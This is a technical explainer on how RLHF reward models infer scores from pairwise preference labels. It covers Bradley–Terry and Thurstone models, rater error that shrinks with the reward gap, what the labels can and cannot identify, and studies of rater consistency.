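# What reward models can recover from preference labels whose errors depend on the reward gap

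## How choices between two answers become a reward model

A reward model scores answers to a prompt, with higher scores for better answers. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to produce answers that people prefer. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, without scoring either, and the reward model learns its scores from many thousands of these choices. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the raters are usually human annotators or language models with carefully written prompts.

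Developers collect choices rather than scores because people find it much easier to state a preference than to give scores that mean the same thing from one item to the next (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Developers must then infer the scores from the choices, which requires assumptions about how raters choose.

### One comparison

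Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug. The first answer is cautious and includes a warning about the kidneys. The second is shorter and omits the warning. A rater picks the first. Zhao (2026) discusses a similar medical comparison in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, and points out how little the label contains. The label does not record how much the rater valued caution relative to brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers.

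To turn labels into numbers, we assume that each answer has a true reward, a single number for its quality. The reward gap between two answers with rewards r₁ and r₂ is Δ = r₁ − r₂. If the cautious answer has reward 2 and the short one has reward 1, the gap is 1.

Now imagine that a very large pool of raters judges the same pair, and that 73% of them pick the cautious answer. That share is the choice probability of the pair. Pukdee and colleagues define it by counting: of all the records in which this pair appears, the fraction in which the first answer won. Their definition makes no mention of reward. Choice probabilities exist whether or not raters carry anything like a reward in their heads, and they hold all the preference information in the data. The reward comes in only through a link function, an increasing function F that turns a reward gap into a choice probability:

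P(first answer preferred) = F(Δ)

With two equally good answers F gives 1/2, and swapping the answers turns F(Δ) into 1 − F(Δ).

In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic curve, σ(Δ) = 1/(1+e^(−Δ)). The choice probability is 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3, so raters pick the worse answer less often as the gap grows. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings still used in chess are closely related.

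The formula has implications that could turn out to be false. Under it, odds multiply along a chain, so if raters prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. It also rules out cycles, because no list of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as the standard counterexample.

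### Where the logistic curve comes from

One justification assumes that the rater is noisy. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two things perceives each with some error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. Economists call such models random utility models. The rater perceives the rewards of the two answers as r₁ + ε₁ and r₂ + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random errors, and picks the first answer when r₁ + ε₁ is larger than r₂ + ε₂. The probability of picking the first answer therefore depends on the reward gap r₁ − r₂ and the distribution of the errors.

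The Gumbel distribution is a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many draws, such as the highest flood of the year. If ε has the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability that ε is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)).

1. The rater picks the first answer when ε₂ < ε₁ + Δ. If ε₁ happens to equal t, the probability of this is exp(−e^(−(t+Δ))).
2. Average over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)). The two exponentials combine, and the integrand becomes e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−Δ))).
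3. Substitute s = e^(−t). What remains is the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−Δ))) from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

That is the Bradley–Terry model. If the errors are b times as wide, the same steps give σ(Δ/b). The factor 1/b is the rater sensitivity, β. A higher β means fewer errors at the same gap. A standard fit has no separate β. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the width of the noise can be absorbed into the units of the reward.

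Sun and colleagues also offer a different interpretation of the noise, in which each rater is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, and the randomness comes from which rater happens to get the pair. The formula is the same, so we can't tell from a choice probability of 73% alone whether every rater is inconsistent or 27% of raters consistently prefer the other answer.

Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors. The choice probability is then Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and z is the reward gap divided by the standard deviation of ε₂ − ε₁. This is called the Thurstone or Thurstone–Mosteller model. Hamilton and colleagues recount a psychological argument for Gaussian errors and another for Gumbel errors. The error is roughly Gaussian if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, and typically Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. It is hard to see how anyone could determine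 which of these happens when a person compares two written answers.

For most purposes, the choice between the logistic function σ and the cumulative normal distribution Φ hardly matters, because the two curves nearly coincide once one is rescaled to match the other. Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009) found in *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution* that σ(1.702z) never differs from Φ(z) by more than 0.0095.

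| Gap z (in standard deviations of the noise) | Thurstone, Φ(z) | Bradley–Terry, σ(1.702z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.40% |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.89% |

The two models are therefore hard to tell apart from data. In the chain above, with odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, Bradley–Terry predicts that 85.7% of raters prefer A to C, and Thurstone predicts 86.5%. Even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about seven thousand judgements between A and C for the difference to reach two standard errors.

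The two curves differ much more in the tails. At a gap of 4, the logistic curve implies about 35 times as many errors as the Gaussian one. A choice probability of 99.9% corresponds to a gap of 3.1 under Thurstone and 4.1 under Bradley–Terry, in the same units. Two curves that fit the data about equally well can therefore imply quite different sizes for large gaps.

### The training loss

The usual recipe starts from an existing language model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes how developers add a small linear layer that outputs one number. The prompt and an answer go in together, and the number comes from the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. Call this score r̂. For a prompt x, with y_w the answer that the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected, the loss on that comparison is

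−log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) )

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the scores tie, it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 1 lower, it is 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it is largest for pairs where the scores strongly favor the answer the rater rejected.

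The procedure is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences in reward. Fang and colleagues explain the connection for a fixed list of items. Each comparison becomes a row of data with +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, and the regression coefficients are the rewards. A reward model replaces the list of coefficients with a neural network that computes a reward from the text.

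Because raters disagree, minimising the loss recovers the size of the score difference between two answers as well as which one scores higher. For the pair on which 73% of raters pick the cautious answer, the average loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals 0.73, which makes the difference log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that if the true choice probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form and the model class can represent them, the scores that minimise the loss reproduce those probabilities on the pairs that occur in the data.

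### One judgement per pair

Chatbot rankings resemble chess rankings in that the same competitors meet repeatedly. In the public arena data that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average, and the task is to estimate one number per model.

In reward modelling, by contrast, each answer is a separate player and is typically compared only once. A dataset with N answers then holds N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N. A single judgement also can't show how often raters would disagree. The only rater chose the cautious answer, so its share is 100% and its log-odds are infinite. Minimising the loss on that pair alone would drive the two scores apart without limit.

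The method is workable because one function scores every answer. The comparison about ibuprofen shares features with thousands of others that pair a careful answer with a careless one, and the network in effect pools their labels. If raters chose the careful answer in 73% of the comparisons that the network represents similarly, a reward gap near 1 fits those labels best. This pooling also lets the reward model score answers that no rater has seen, which is necessary because a language model in training keeps producing new ones. Lambert adds that developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

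Sun and colleagues give this some theoretical support. They consider a network that works on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) and assume that the true reward varies smoothly with them. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted reward differences approach the true ones over most of the embedding space. Their error bound grows as choice probabilities approach 0 or 1, because the logistic curve flattens there. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 moves the choice probability by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 5 to 6 moves it by less than half a point. Comparisons with a large gap therefore give little information about its size, while close ones, on which raters err most, give a good deal. However, the theorem assumes that choices follow the logistic curve. Pooling comparisons makes up for the missing repeat judgements but does not test that assumption.

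### What it means for a reward to be identified

Some facts about the reward stay out of reach however many labels there are. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the choice probabilities fix it, so that unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. The level of the reward fails this test, as the running example shows:

- Rewards 2 and 1: the gap is 1 and the choice probability is σ(1) = 73%.
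- Add 5 to both, giving 7 and 6: the gap is 1 and the choice probability is σ(1) = 73%.

No set of choices can distinguish between sets of scores that differ only by a constant. For a single list of items, such as chess players, a convention settles the matter, for example making the ratings sum to zero. The choices determine less about a reward model's scores, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. Zhao proves that adding a different constant for every prompt also leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. A score of 7 for a poem and 3 for a piece of code therefore does not mean that the poem is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses poems and code that raters never compare with each other as an example of a comparison with no grounding in the data. The network still outputs both scores, with no sign that comparing them is meaningless.

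### What the scores are for

A reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In KL-regularised training, developers train the language model to produce answers with high reward, but penalise it for moving away from a reference model, normally the version from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Zhao derives the ideal result for a fixed prompt, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. With λ = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. The arbitrary constant for each prompt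 cancels in both uses, but the result of KL-regularised training depends directly on the size of the gaps.

Preference labels might reveal only the order of the true rewards, or also how the gaps between them compare, or even the scale of those gaps. Suppose three answers to one prompt have true rewards 3, 2 and 0. Squaring the rewards gives 9, 4 and 0, which keeps the order, so best-of-n selection would return the same answer. But squaring changes how the gaps compare. The step from 0 to 2 was larger than the step from 2 to 3, and after squaring it is smaller, 4 against 5. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves this comparison and changes only the scale. If the labels also revealed the scale, they would show that the steps are 2 and 1 rather than 20 and 10, and only an added constant would remain unknown. A Bradley–Terry fit outputs numbers with a definite scale in all three cases, because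 the logistic curve in its loss supplies one.

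## Rater error that shrinks as the reward gap grows

The clean label of a pair is the answer with the higher true reward, so it depends only on the sign of the reward gap Δ. The rater's choice is a noisy copy of the clean label, and the rater error rate is the probability that the two differ. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore also a model of label noise, although its formula has no error term.

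With rater sensitivity β, raters pick the first answer with probability σ(βΔ). If the first answer is better, the error rate is 1 − σ(βΔ), which equals σ(−βΔ). If the second is better, Δ is negative and the error rate is σ(βΔ). Both cases come to

rater error rate = σ(−β|Δ|)

With β = 1, the error rate falls from almost 50% at the smallest gaps to 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. On the ibuprofen question, the 27% of raters who prefer the short answer are all wrong.

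Noise is gap-dependent when the error rate falls as the reward gap grows and depends on nothing else about the pair. The second condition is demanding because it implies that raters err as often when comparing two poems as when comparing two mathematical proofs, provided the reward gaps are equal.

### Uniform flips and errors with other causes

The simplest alternative is uniform noise, in which raters pick the worse answer with the same probability τ on every pair. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives that a label that is positive with probability η before the flips is positive with probability (1 − 2τ)η + τ after them. A clean label has η equal to 1 or 0, so every choice probability becomes 1 − τ or τ. If τ is 20%, then 80% of raters pick the better answer whether it is slightly better or vastly better. A reward model could recover the order of the rewards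 from such labels but not the sizes of the gaps, and the same would be true with perfect raters. Choices carry information about the sizes only because raters make more mistakes on close pairs.

The two kinds of noise can also occur together. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model except on 10% of comparisons, where they lose attention and choose at random. Half of those random choices are wrong, so the same formula applies with τ = 5%, and the error rate levels off at 5% instead of falling to zero.

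| Reward gap (β = 1) | Error rate, Bradley–Terry | Error rate, uniform flips | Error rate, Bradley–Terry with lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 20% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 20% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 20% | 5.6% |

Bradley–Terry errors are common but cause little loss of reward. Someone who follows a single label loses, on average, reward equal to the gap times the error rate. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, this loss peaks at about 0.28, at a gap of about 1.3. If 20% of labels are flipped regardless of the gap, the loss grows in proportion to the gap, reaching 0.6 at a gap of 3 and 1.0 at a gap of 5.

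Errors can also depend on features of the pair other than the reward gap. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives two examples from simulated robots: a rater may confuse two recordings because they look alike, or may overlook a small but important detail, such as a ball that is barely visible. Errors caused by similarity are not gap-dependent, because answers that look alike can still have a large reward gap. For example, two answers about ibuprofen could be identical except that one recommends 200 mg and the other 2,000 mg. Two answers can also differ in every sentence and be equally good.

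### Posterior-dependent noise

Statisticians studied this kind of error before anyone trained a reward model. In their setting, each item x has a clean posterior η(x), the probability that its label is positive before corruption. An ambiguous photograph might have a clean posterior of 0.6 for "cat". Noise is posterior-dependent when the chance that a label is flipped depends on η(x), and flips are typically most likely near η(x) = 1/2. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study a general version called boundary-consistent noise. They consider it a reasonable model of human annotation because people should make more mistakes on harder items.

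In general, the two sources of uncertainty can't be separated using the observed labels alone. If the flip probability of an item is ρ(x) whichever label is correct, the observed probability of a positive label is (1 − 2ρ(x))η(x) + ρ(x), which gives one equation for two unknowns. An observed 70% could mean that η is 0.7 and no labels are flipped, that η is 0.9 and 25% are flipped, or that η is 1 and 30% are flipped.

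When preference data have a true reward, the clean label is certain, so η is either 1 or 0 and no longer distinguishes hard pairs from easy ones. The noise therefore has to depend on something else. Menon and colleagues let the flip probability depend on a score that orders the items. In their simplest example, η jumps from 0 to 1 where the score crosses zero, and errors become rarer as the score moves away from zero in either direction. If the score is the reward gap, this is gap-dependent noise. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, make the same connection for random utility models. They write the error rate as F(−|Δ|), where F is the link function and Δ is the reward gap, which covers both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone.

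With η fixed at 1 or 0, the choice probability p is 1 − e if the first answer is better and e if the second is better, where e is the error rate. As long as raters do better than chance, the majority choice is the clean label, and e is the smaller of p and 1 − p. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives a more complicated condition under which noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. When η is 1 or 0, that condition reduces to an error rate below one half.

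A pair's error rate is always a function of its observed choice probability, whatever causes the errors. A 60/40 split means a 40% error rate whether the answers are close in quality, the crucial detail is hard to see, or the raters are tired. Assuming gap-dependent noise also means using one link function to convert every such split into a reward gap.

*Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker assumption. It allows any error rate where η is near 1/2 and limits the rate only where the clean label is fairly certain. The limit falls to zero as η approaches 1, so applying it literally to pairs with a certain clean label would require perfect raters. For preferences, the natural version would limit the error rate above some reward gap and assume nothing below it. Raters could then be wrong more than half the time on close pairs, as happens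 when they share a bias.

Close pairs take many votes to settle even when the noise is well behaved. For raters with β = 1, putting the expected majority two standard errors away from a tie takes about 19 independent votes when the gap is 1 and about 1,600 when it is 0.1. Close pairs also weaken the theoretical guarantees. Menon and colleagues bound a classifier's error on clean labels by its error on noisy ones, multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the highest flip probability of any item. Under Bradley–Terry, ρ approaches one half as the gap shrinks to zero, and the bound becomes useless. Ge and colleagues prove that for any link function without a jump at zero, no algorithm can efficiently learn to predict the clean labels for every possible distribution of pairs, even when the reward is a simple weighted sum of known features. Their proof uses a distribution made up entirely of nearly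 tied pairs. They get a positive result by assuming, among other things, that the distribution of pairs is well behaved. This seems a mild restriction for most uses, since confusing two nearly equal answers does little harm.

### Rater error or real disagreement

A 60/40 split, like the 73% on the ibuprofen question, could come from inconsistent raters or from consistent raters who disagree with each other. If one answer contains a subtle mistake that every rater is looking for, each might have a 60% chance of picking the right answer. If the answers differ in tone, 60% of people might firmly prefer one tone and 40% the other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes explicit a common assumption in reward modelling, the population view, in which each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population.

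If two very large pools of raters fit these explanations, a single label from either pool favours the first answer with probability 60%. In both pools, ten labels from ten different raters split exactly six to four with probability 25%. Every other split also has the same probability in both pools, so no number of labels on the pair can distinguish the pools if each rater labels it only once.

Asking the same rater twice can distinguish random error from fixed differences in preference. If each judgement is independent and has a 60% chance of being correct, the two answers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If every rater has a fixed preference, the two answers always agree. Recording who labelled each pair could also help, provided that people who like a certain tone in one comparison tend to like it in others. A standard preference dataset, with one anonymous label per pair, has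 neither repeated judgements nor rater identities.

The word "error" means something different under each explanation. If raters are looking for a fact, overruling the 40% corrects a mistake. If they differ in taste, nobody is wrong, the true reward describes the pool of raters, and an "error" is a vote against the majority. The gap also changes meaning. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, a 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.41. When tastes differ, this measures how lopsided opinion is, but it is weak evidence of how much anybody cares, since the 60% might have a mild preference and the 40% a strong one.

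Some raters may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that aggregation recovers a true signal when raters disagree. It describes a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to choices with no underlying preference, and argues that the field has no tools yet for assessing where a given label falls on it. Raters without a preference would push the split in labels towards 50/50, as a small reward gap would.

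### Average accuracy over many pairs

Sun and colleagues keep the idea that accuracy depends on the gap but drop the logistic curve. They assume that a rater picks the better answer with probability ξ(|Δ|), where ξ is any increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. They base this on psychological research into how people tell similar things apart. The function need not reach 1, so the assumption allows errors that persist at large gaps. In a web summary of the work, Sun, Shen and Ton describe two extremes, a perfect rater who detects any difference, however small, and a very poor one who guesses even when the difference is large.

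They return to the logistic case, assume that a language model generates both answers to a prompt, and derive the average accuracy over a whole dataset in a few steps.

1. Each answer's reward is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with variance s². The reward gap is then Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2s².
2. Multiplying the gap by the rater sensitivity gives a scaled gap z = βΔ, with variance v = 2β²s².
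3. A rater picks the better answer with probability σ(|z|). The average accuracy is the mean of σ(|z|) over the distribution of z, which has to be computed numerically.

Sun and colleagues report average accuracies of 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3% for β²s² equal to 1, 2, 4 and 10. Recomputing the average gives these values when the variance of the scaled gap is 1, 2, 4 and 10. But in their formula for the distribution of accuracy, the scaled gap has variance 2β²s², as in step 2, so their examples omit a factor of two. The corrected accuracies are several percentage points higher.

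| β²s² | Average accuracy as published | Variance of the scaled gap, 2β²s² | Average accuracy recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 2 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 4 | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 8 | 82.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 20 | 88.3% |

The slip does not affect the argument that better raters and more varied answers improve the labels in the same way, since only the product βs matters. An average accuracy of 78% could come from sharp raters comparing similar answers or from weak raters comparing very different ones.

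The errors are also concentrated among close pairs. When the scaled gap has variance 2, about 52% of pairs have a scaled gap below 1, and they account for 73% of all errors. The 3% of pairs with a scaled gap above 3 account for less than 0.5% of errors. Measuring accuracy directly requires clean labels, but agreement between raters can be measured without them, and it is lower than accuracy. In this example, raters are right 72.5% of the time, but two independent raters agree on only about 64% of pairs.

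Sun and colleagues use the calculation to argue for comparing answers to different prompts. These comparisons have larger reward gaps on average if some prompts tend to get better answers than others. They prove that average accuracy then rises or stays the same when the reward distributions are symmetric with a single peak and ξ rises ever more slowly with the gap. For example, if β and s are both 1 and the average reward of a prompt's answers has variance 1 across prompts, the variance of the scaled gap rises from 2 to 4 and average accuracy rises from 72.5% to 77.8%. The argument depends on the same ξ applying to both kinds of comparison, which is doubtful when a rater has to judge whether a poem answers its prompt better than a program answers a different one.

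### Agreement by stated preference strength

It is difficult to check whether errors become rarer as the reward gap grows, because nobody observes the gap. Researchers usually substitute the rater's own statement of how much better the chosen answer is. But a rater who badly misperceives a pair may confidently report a large difference, so a rating of "much better" can result from a large true gap or a large error of perception.

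HelpSteer3 is a preference dataset from Nvidia in which several people rate each pair on a scale from slight to strong preference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audits it by setting aside one rater's vote and predicting that vote from the others. The audit includes only pairs that have at least three votes and on which all the other raters favour the same answer. It scores preference strength from 1 to 3 and groups the votes by the other raters' average.

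| Average strength among the other raters | Votes set aside | Share that agree in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (above 1.5, below 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

Disagreement falls as stated strength rises. The difference between the low and high groups is 3.65 percentage points (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32), and a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 votes, shows a difference of 4.2 percentage points. But the levels are hard to accept as ordinary human judgement. The upper two groups contain no disagreements among 3,929 votes, although one misclick per thousand votes would have produced about four. Selection probably explains part of this, since the audit leaves out pairs on which the other raters disagree. Filtering before the release could explain the rest. If, for instance, the dataset kept only pairs whose ratings lay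 within two points of each other, a slight preference for one answer could never appear beside a clear preference for the other. According to the audit, the perfect scores do not imply universal agreement.

The data also cannot establish why stronger preferences are more reproducible. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* acknowledges that either a larger reward gap or less noise at the same gap would produce this pattern. The data therefore support the claim that the error rate falls as stated preference strength rises, but not the stronger claim that it depends on the gap alone.

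### Repeated judgements of the same pair

People often change their preference when they judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had originally called the answer slightly better and 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had called it much better.

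Disagreement between people cannot explain these changes, because each participant is compared only with their own earlier choice. If the two judgements were independent and equally accurate, 68% consistency would correspond to an accuracy of 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By the same calculation, accuracy would be about 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. These figures are rough, because some of the changes may be moves to the scale's "about the same" option rather than reversals, and some participants may really have changed their minds. The difference between slight and strong preferences is also only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

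The results suggest an error rate of around 15% for strong preferences, compared with zero in the HelpSteer3 audit. The rate could still fall below 15% at larger gaps, since participants may have said "much better" about some pairs with moderate gaps. Finding where the error rate levels off requires pairs whose gap is certain to be large. Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, come close. The researchers removed 151 of the 972 original judgements because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour, so raw labels evidently include some that have little to do with the reward gap. They then used only the "much better" pairs for their reward model. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close comparisons, which are the most informative about the size of gaps in a Bradley–Terry fit.

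Repetition alone can make an AI rater look much more reliable than it is. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) had a language model play the part of different users and judge the same 451 pairs of summaries twice, about thirteen hours apart. When the model reached a decision, it was largely the same both times, and most of the variation was in whether it reached one at all. But in 16.5% to 36.3% of the comparisons, depending on the setting, its preference changed when the two answers swapped places. A rater that always gives the same label to the same input has a choice probability of 0 or 1, however close the answers are, so repeating the question reveals nothing about the gap. Swapping the order exposes some of the errors, but either a small gap or a fixed preference for whichever answer comes first could cause them.

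### Feature-dependent noise in simulation

Simulated tasks avoid the problem of unobserved rewards because the true reward is known. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots from comparisons between recordings of their behaviour. A program used the true reward to label each pair correctly, then corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels in different patterns. Most of the experiments used a learning method designed to filter out wrong labels, so the results depend partly on how well the filter works for each pattern.

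Margin-dependent noise differs from gap-dependent noise in two ways. First, it affects the pairs that the current reward model scores most nearly equal, which may not be the pairs with the smallest true gap. Second, it flips every label in that group, so the labels are all wrong and the errors reinforce each other. Under gap-dependent noise, labels for the closest pairs are right about half the time, and their errors tend to cancel over many comparisons.

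The damage varied with the task. On a running task with 30% of labels flipped, the average final score was 473 with uniform flips and 182 with margin-dependent noise. On a walking task at the same rate, it was 363 with uniform flips and 498 with margin-dependent noise. Each figure averages five runs that differed widely, so these comparisons are uncertain.

In another pattern, labels were most likely to be wrong when the two recordings were physically similar. With 40% of labels wrong, the walking robot scored 360 under this pattern and 120 under uniform flips. Li and colleagues suggest that similar recordings usually earn similar rewards, so mislabeling them does little harm to the learned reward. But a four-legged robot did worse with this pattern than with uniform flips at every noise level.

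They also used vision-language models (language models that accept images) as raters. These models, from the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL family, now several generations old, compared images from two tasks, keeping a pole upright on a cart and pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm. For comparison, they matched each rater with a counterpart that had the same overall error rate but uniformly distributed errors.

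| Task and rater | Error rate | Score with the model's labels | Score with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 7B model | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole, 32B model | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole, 72B model | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Ball, 7B model | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Ball, 32B model | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Ball, 72B model | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabeled almost half of the pole comparisons, but its labels still trained a far better controller than labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model making most of its mistakes on images that looked alike. Labels from the 32B and 72B models gave worse results than uniform flips on the pole task, but each of those results comes from a single run.

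On the ball task, none of the raters' labels produced a controller that solved the problem. Mistakes again often involved similar images, but the goal also sometimes hid most of the ball, and the model could miss it, as a person might. A larger reward gap does not make a hidden ball easier to see, so these errors can keep a rater's error rate above zero even when one outcome is much better than the other.

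## What is recovered when the error curve is known

Suppose we know the link function F, and therefore how often raters err at every reward gap. If F rises without flat stretches, each choice probability p belongs to exactly one gap, F⁻¹(p). Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the odds p/(1 − p) equal e^Δ, and taking the logarithm gives

Δ = log( p / (1 − p) )

The reward gap is the log-odds of the choice probability. A 90% majority corresponds to a gap of 2.2, a 99% majority to 4.6, and a 99.9% majority to 6.9.

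The gaps give rewards once one answer's reward is set to zero and the others are measured from it. If A is 1.1 above B and B is 0.7 above C, then A is 1.8 above C, even if nobody compared A with C. But a chain of comparisons must connect the answers. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) points out that if the answers fall into groups that are never compared with each other, no amount of data can rank two answers from different groups.

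The answers to each prompt normally form one such group, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. A comparison between answers to different prompts joins two groups and removes one constant. With 1,000 prompts, 999 comparisons that connect all the prompts would leave a single constant, provided that enough raters judge each comparison and that they follow the same link function across prompts as within them.

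When a reward model computes scores from features, preference labels can also fail to determine the weight of each feature. *The Missing Coefficients* treats the reward as a weighted sum of known quality scores and infers the weights from choices. The choices carry information only about directions in which the compared answers differ. If the more accurate answer in every pair were also longer, by an amount proportional to the difference in accuracy, the choices would determine one combination of the weights on accuracy and length, but not either weight alone.

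### Rater sensitivity and the reward scale

If raters have sensitivity β, the log-odds that they prefer the better answer equal βΔ, where Δ is the reward gap, so their choices determine only this product. For example, rewards of 0 and 2 with β = 0.5 and rewards of 0 and 1 with β = 1 both predict that 73% of raters prefer the better answer. Collecting more pairs doesn't separate β from Δ, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

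*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) expresses this through Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. When the gap and β are both unknown, the information matrix for a pair has rank one. Every label on the pair gives information about the same combination of the two unknowns, so collecting more labels on that pair doesn't help separate them.

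A standard fit sets β to 1, so the fitted gaps are in units of rater noise. A fitted gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. If crowdworkers have β = 1 and experts have β = 2, a true gap of 1 becomes a fitted gap of 1 with the crowdworkers' labels and 2 with the experts'. The reward model trained on the experts' labels therefore has scores twice as spread out, although the answers are no further apart in quality. This makes the spread of scores a poor basis for comparing reward models trained on different raters' labels.

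*The Missing Coefficients* sets the scale by convention, without measuring it. It requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so the weights and the noise level can be estimated together. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scale ambiguity also affects models where each answer has its own noise level, unless extra labels compare single answers with fixed quality thresholds.

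Ratios between reward gaps do not depend on β. If the log-odds are 2 for one pair and 1 for another, the first gap is twice the second for any β. If the error curve is known to be logistic but β is unknown, the labels therefore determine the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps. Knowing β would also determine the scale of the gaps.

### Why errors reveal the size of a gap

If raters never erred, every positive gap would have a choice probability of 1, so F could not be inverted. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 would produce the same labels as their squares, 9, 4 and 0. Raters with β = 1 label the two sets differently. With the original rewards, 73% prefer the best answer to the middle one and 88% prefer the middle one to the worst. With the squared rewards, the figures are 99.3% and 98.2%.

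In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove general results of this kind for an agent that acts step by step. Each step takes the agent from one state to another and earns a reward. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of steps, and a trajectory fragment is a finite one. The return is the total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Raters compare returns. The noisy raters follow Bradley–Terry with a known β, and labels are unlimited.

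- Theorem 3.8: noisy comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward of every step that can occur.
- Theorem 3.9: noisy comparisons between trajectories that begin in a starting state determine their returns up to one shared constant.
- Theorem 3.10: errorless comparisons between fragments never determine the scale of the rewards. In some environments they leave open any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero.

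Theorem 3.8 leaves no unknown constant in the reward because a fragment can be empty, and an empty fragment has a return of zero by definition. The reward of a single step is the log-odds of preferring that step to an empty fragment, divided by β. Chatbot comparisons have no such zero point, since even a blank answer has some unknown reward.

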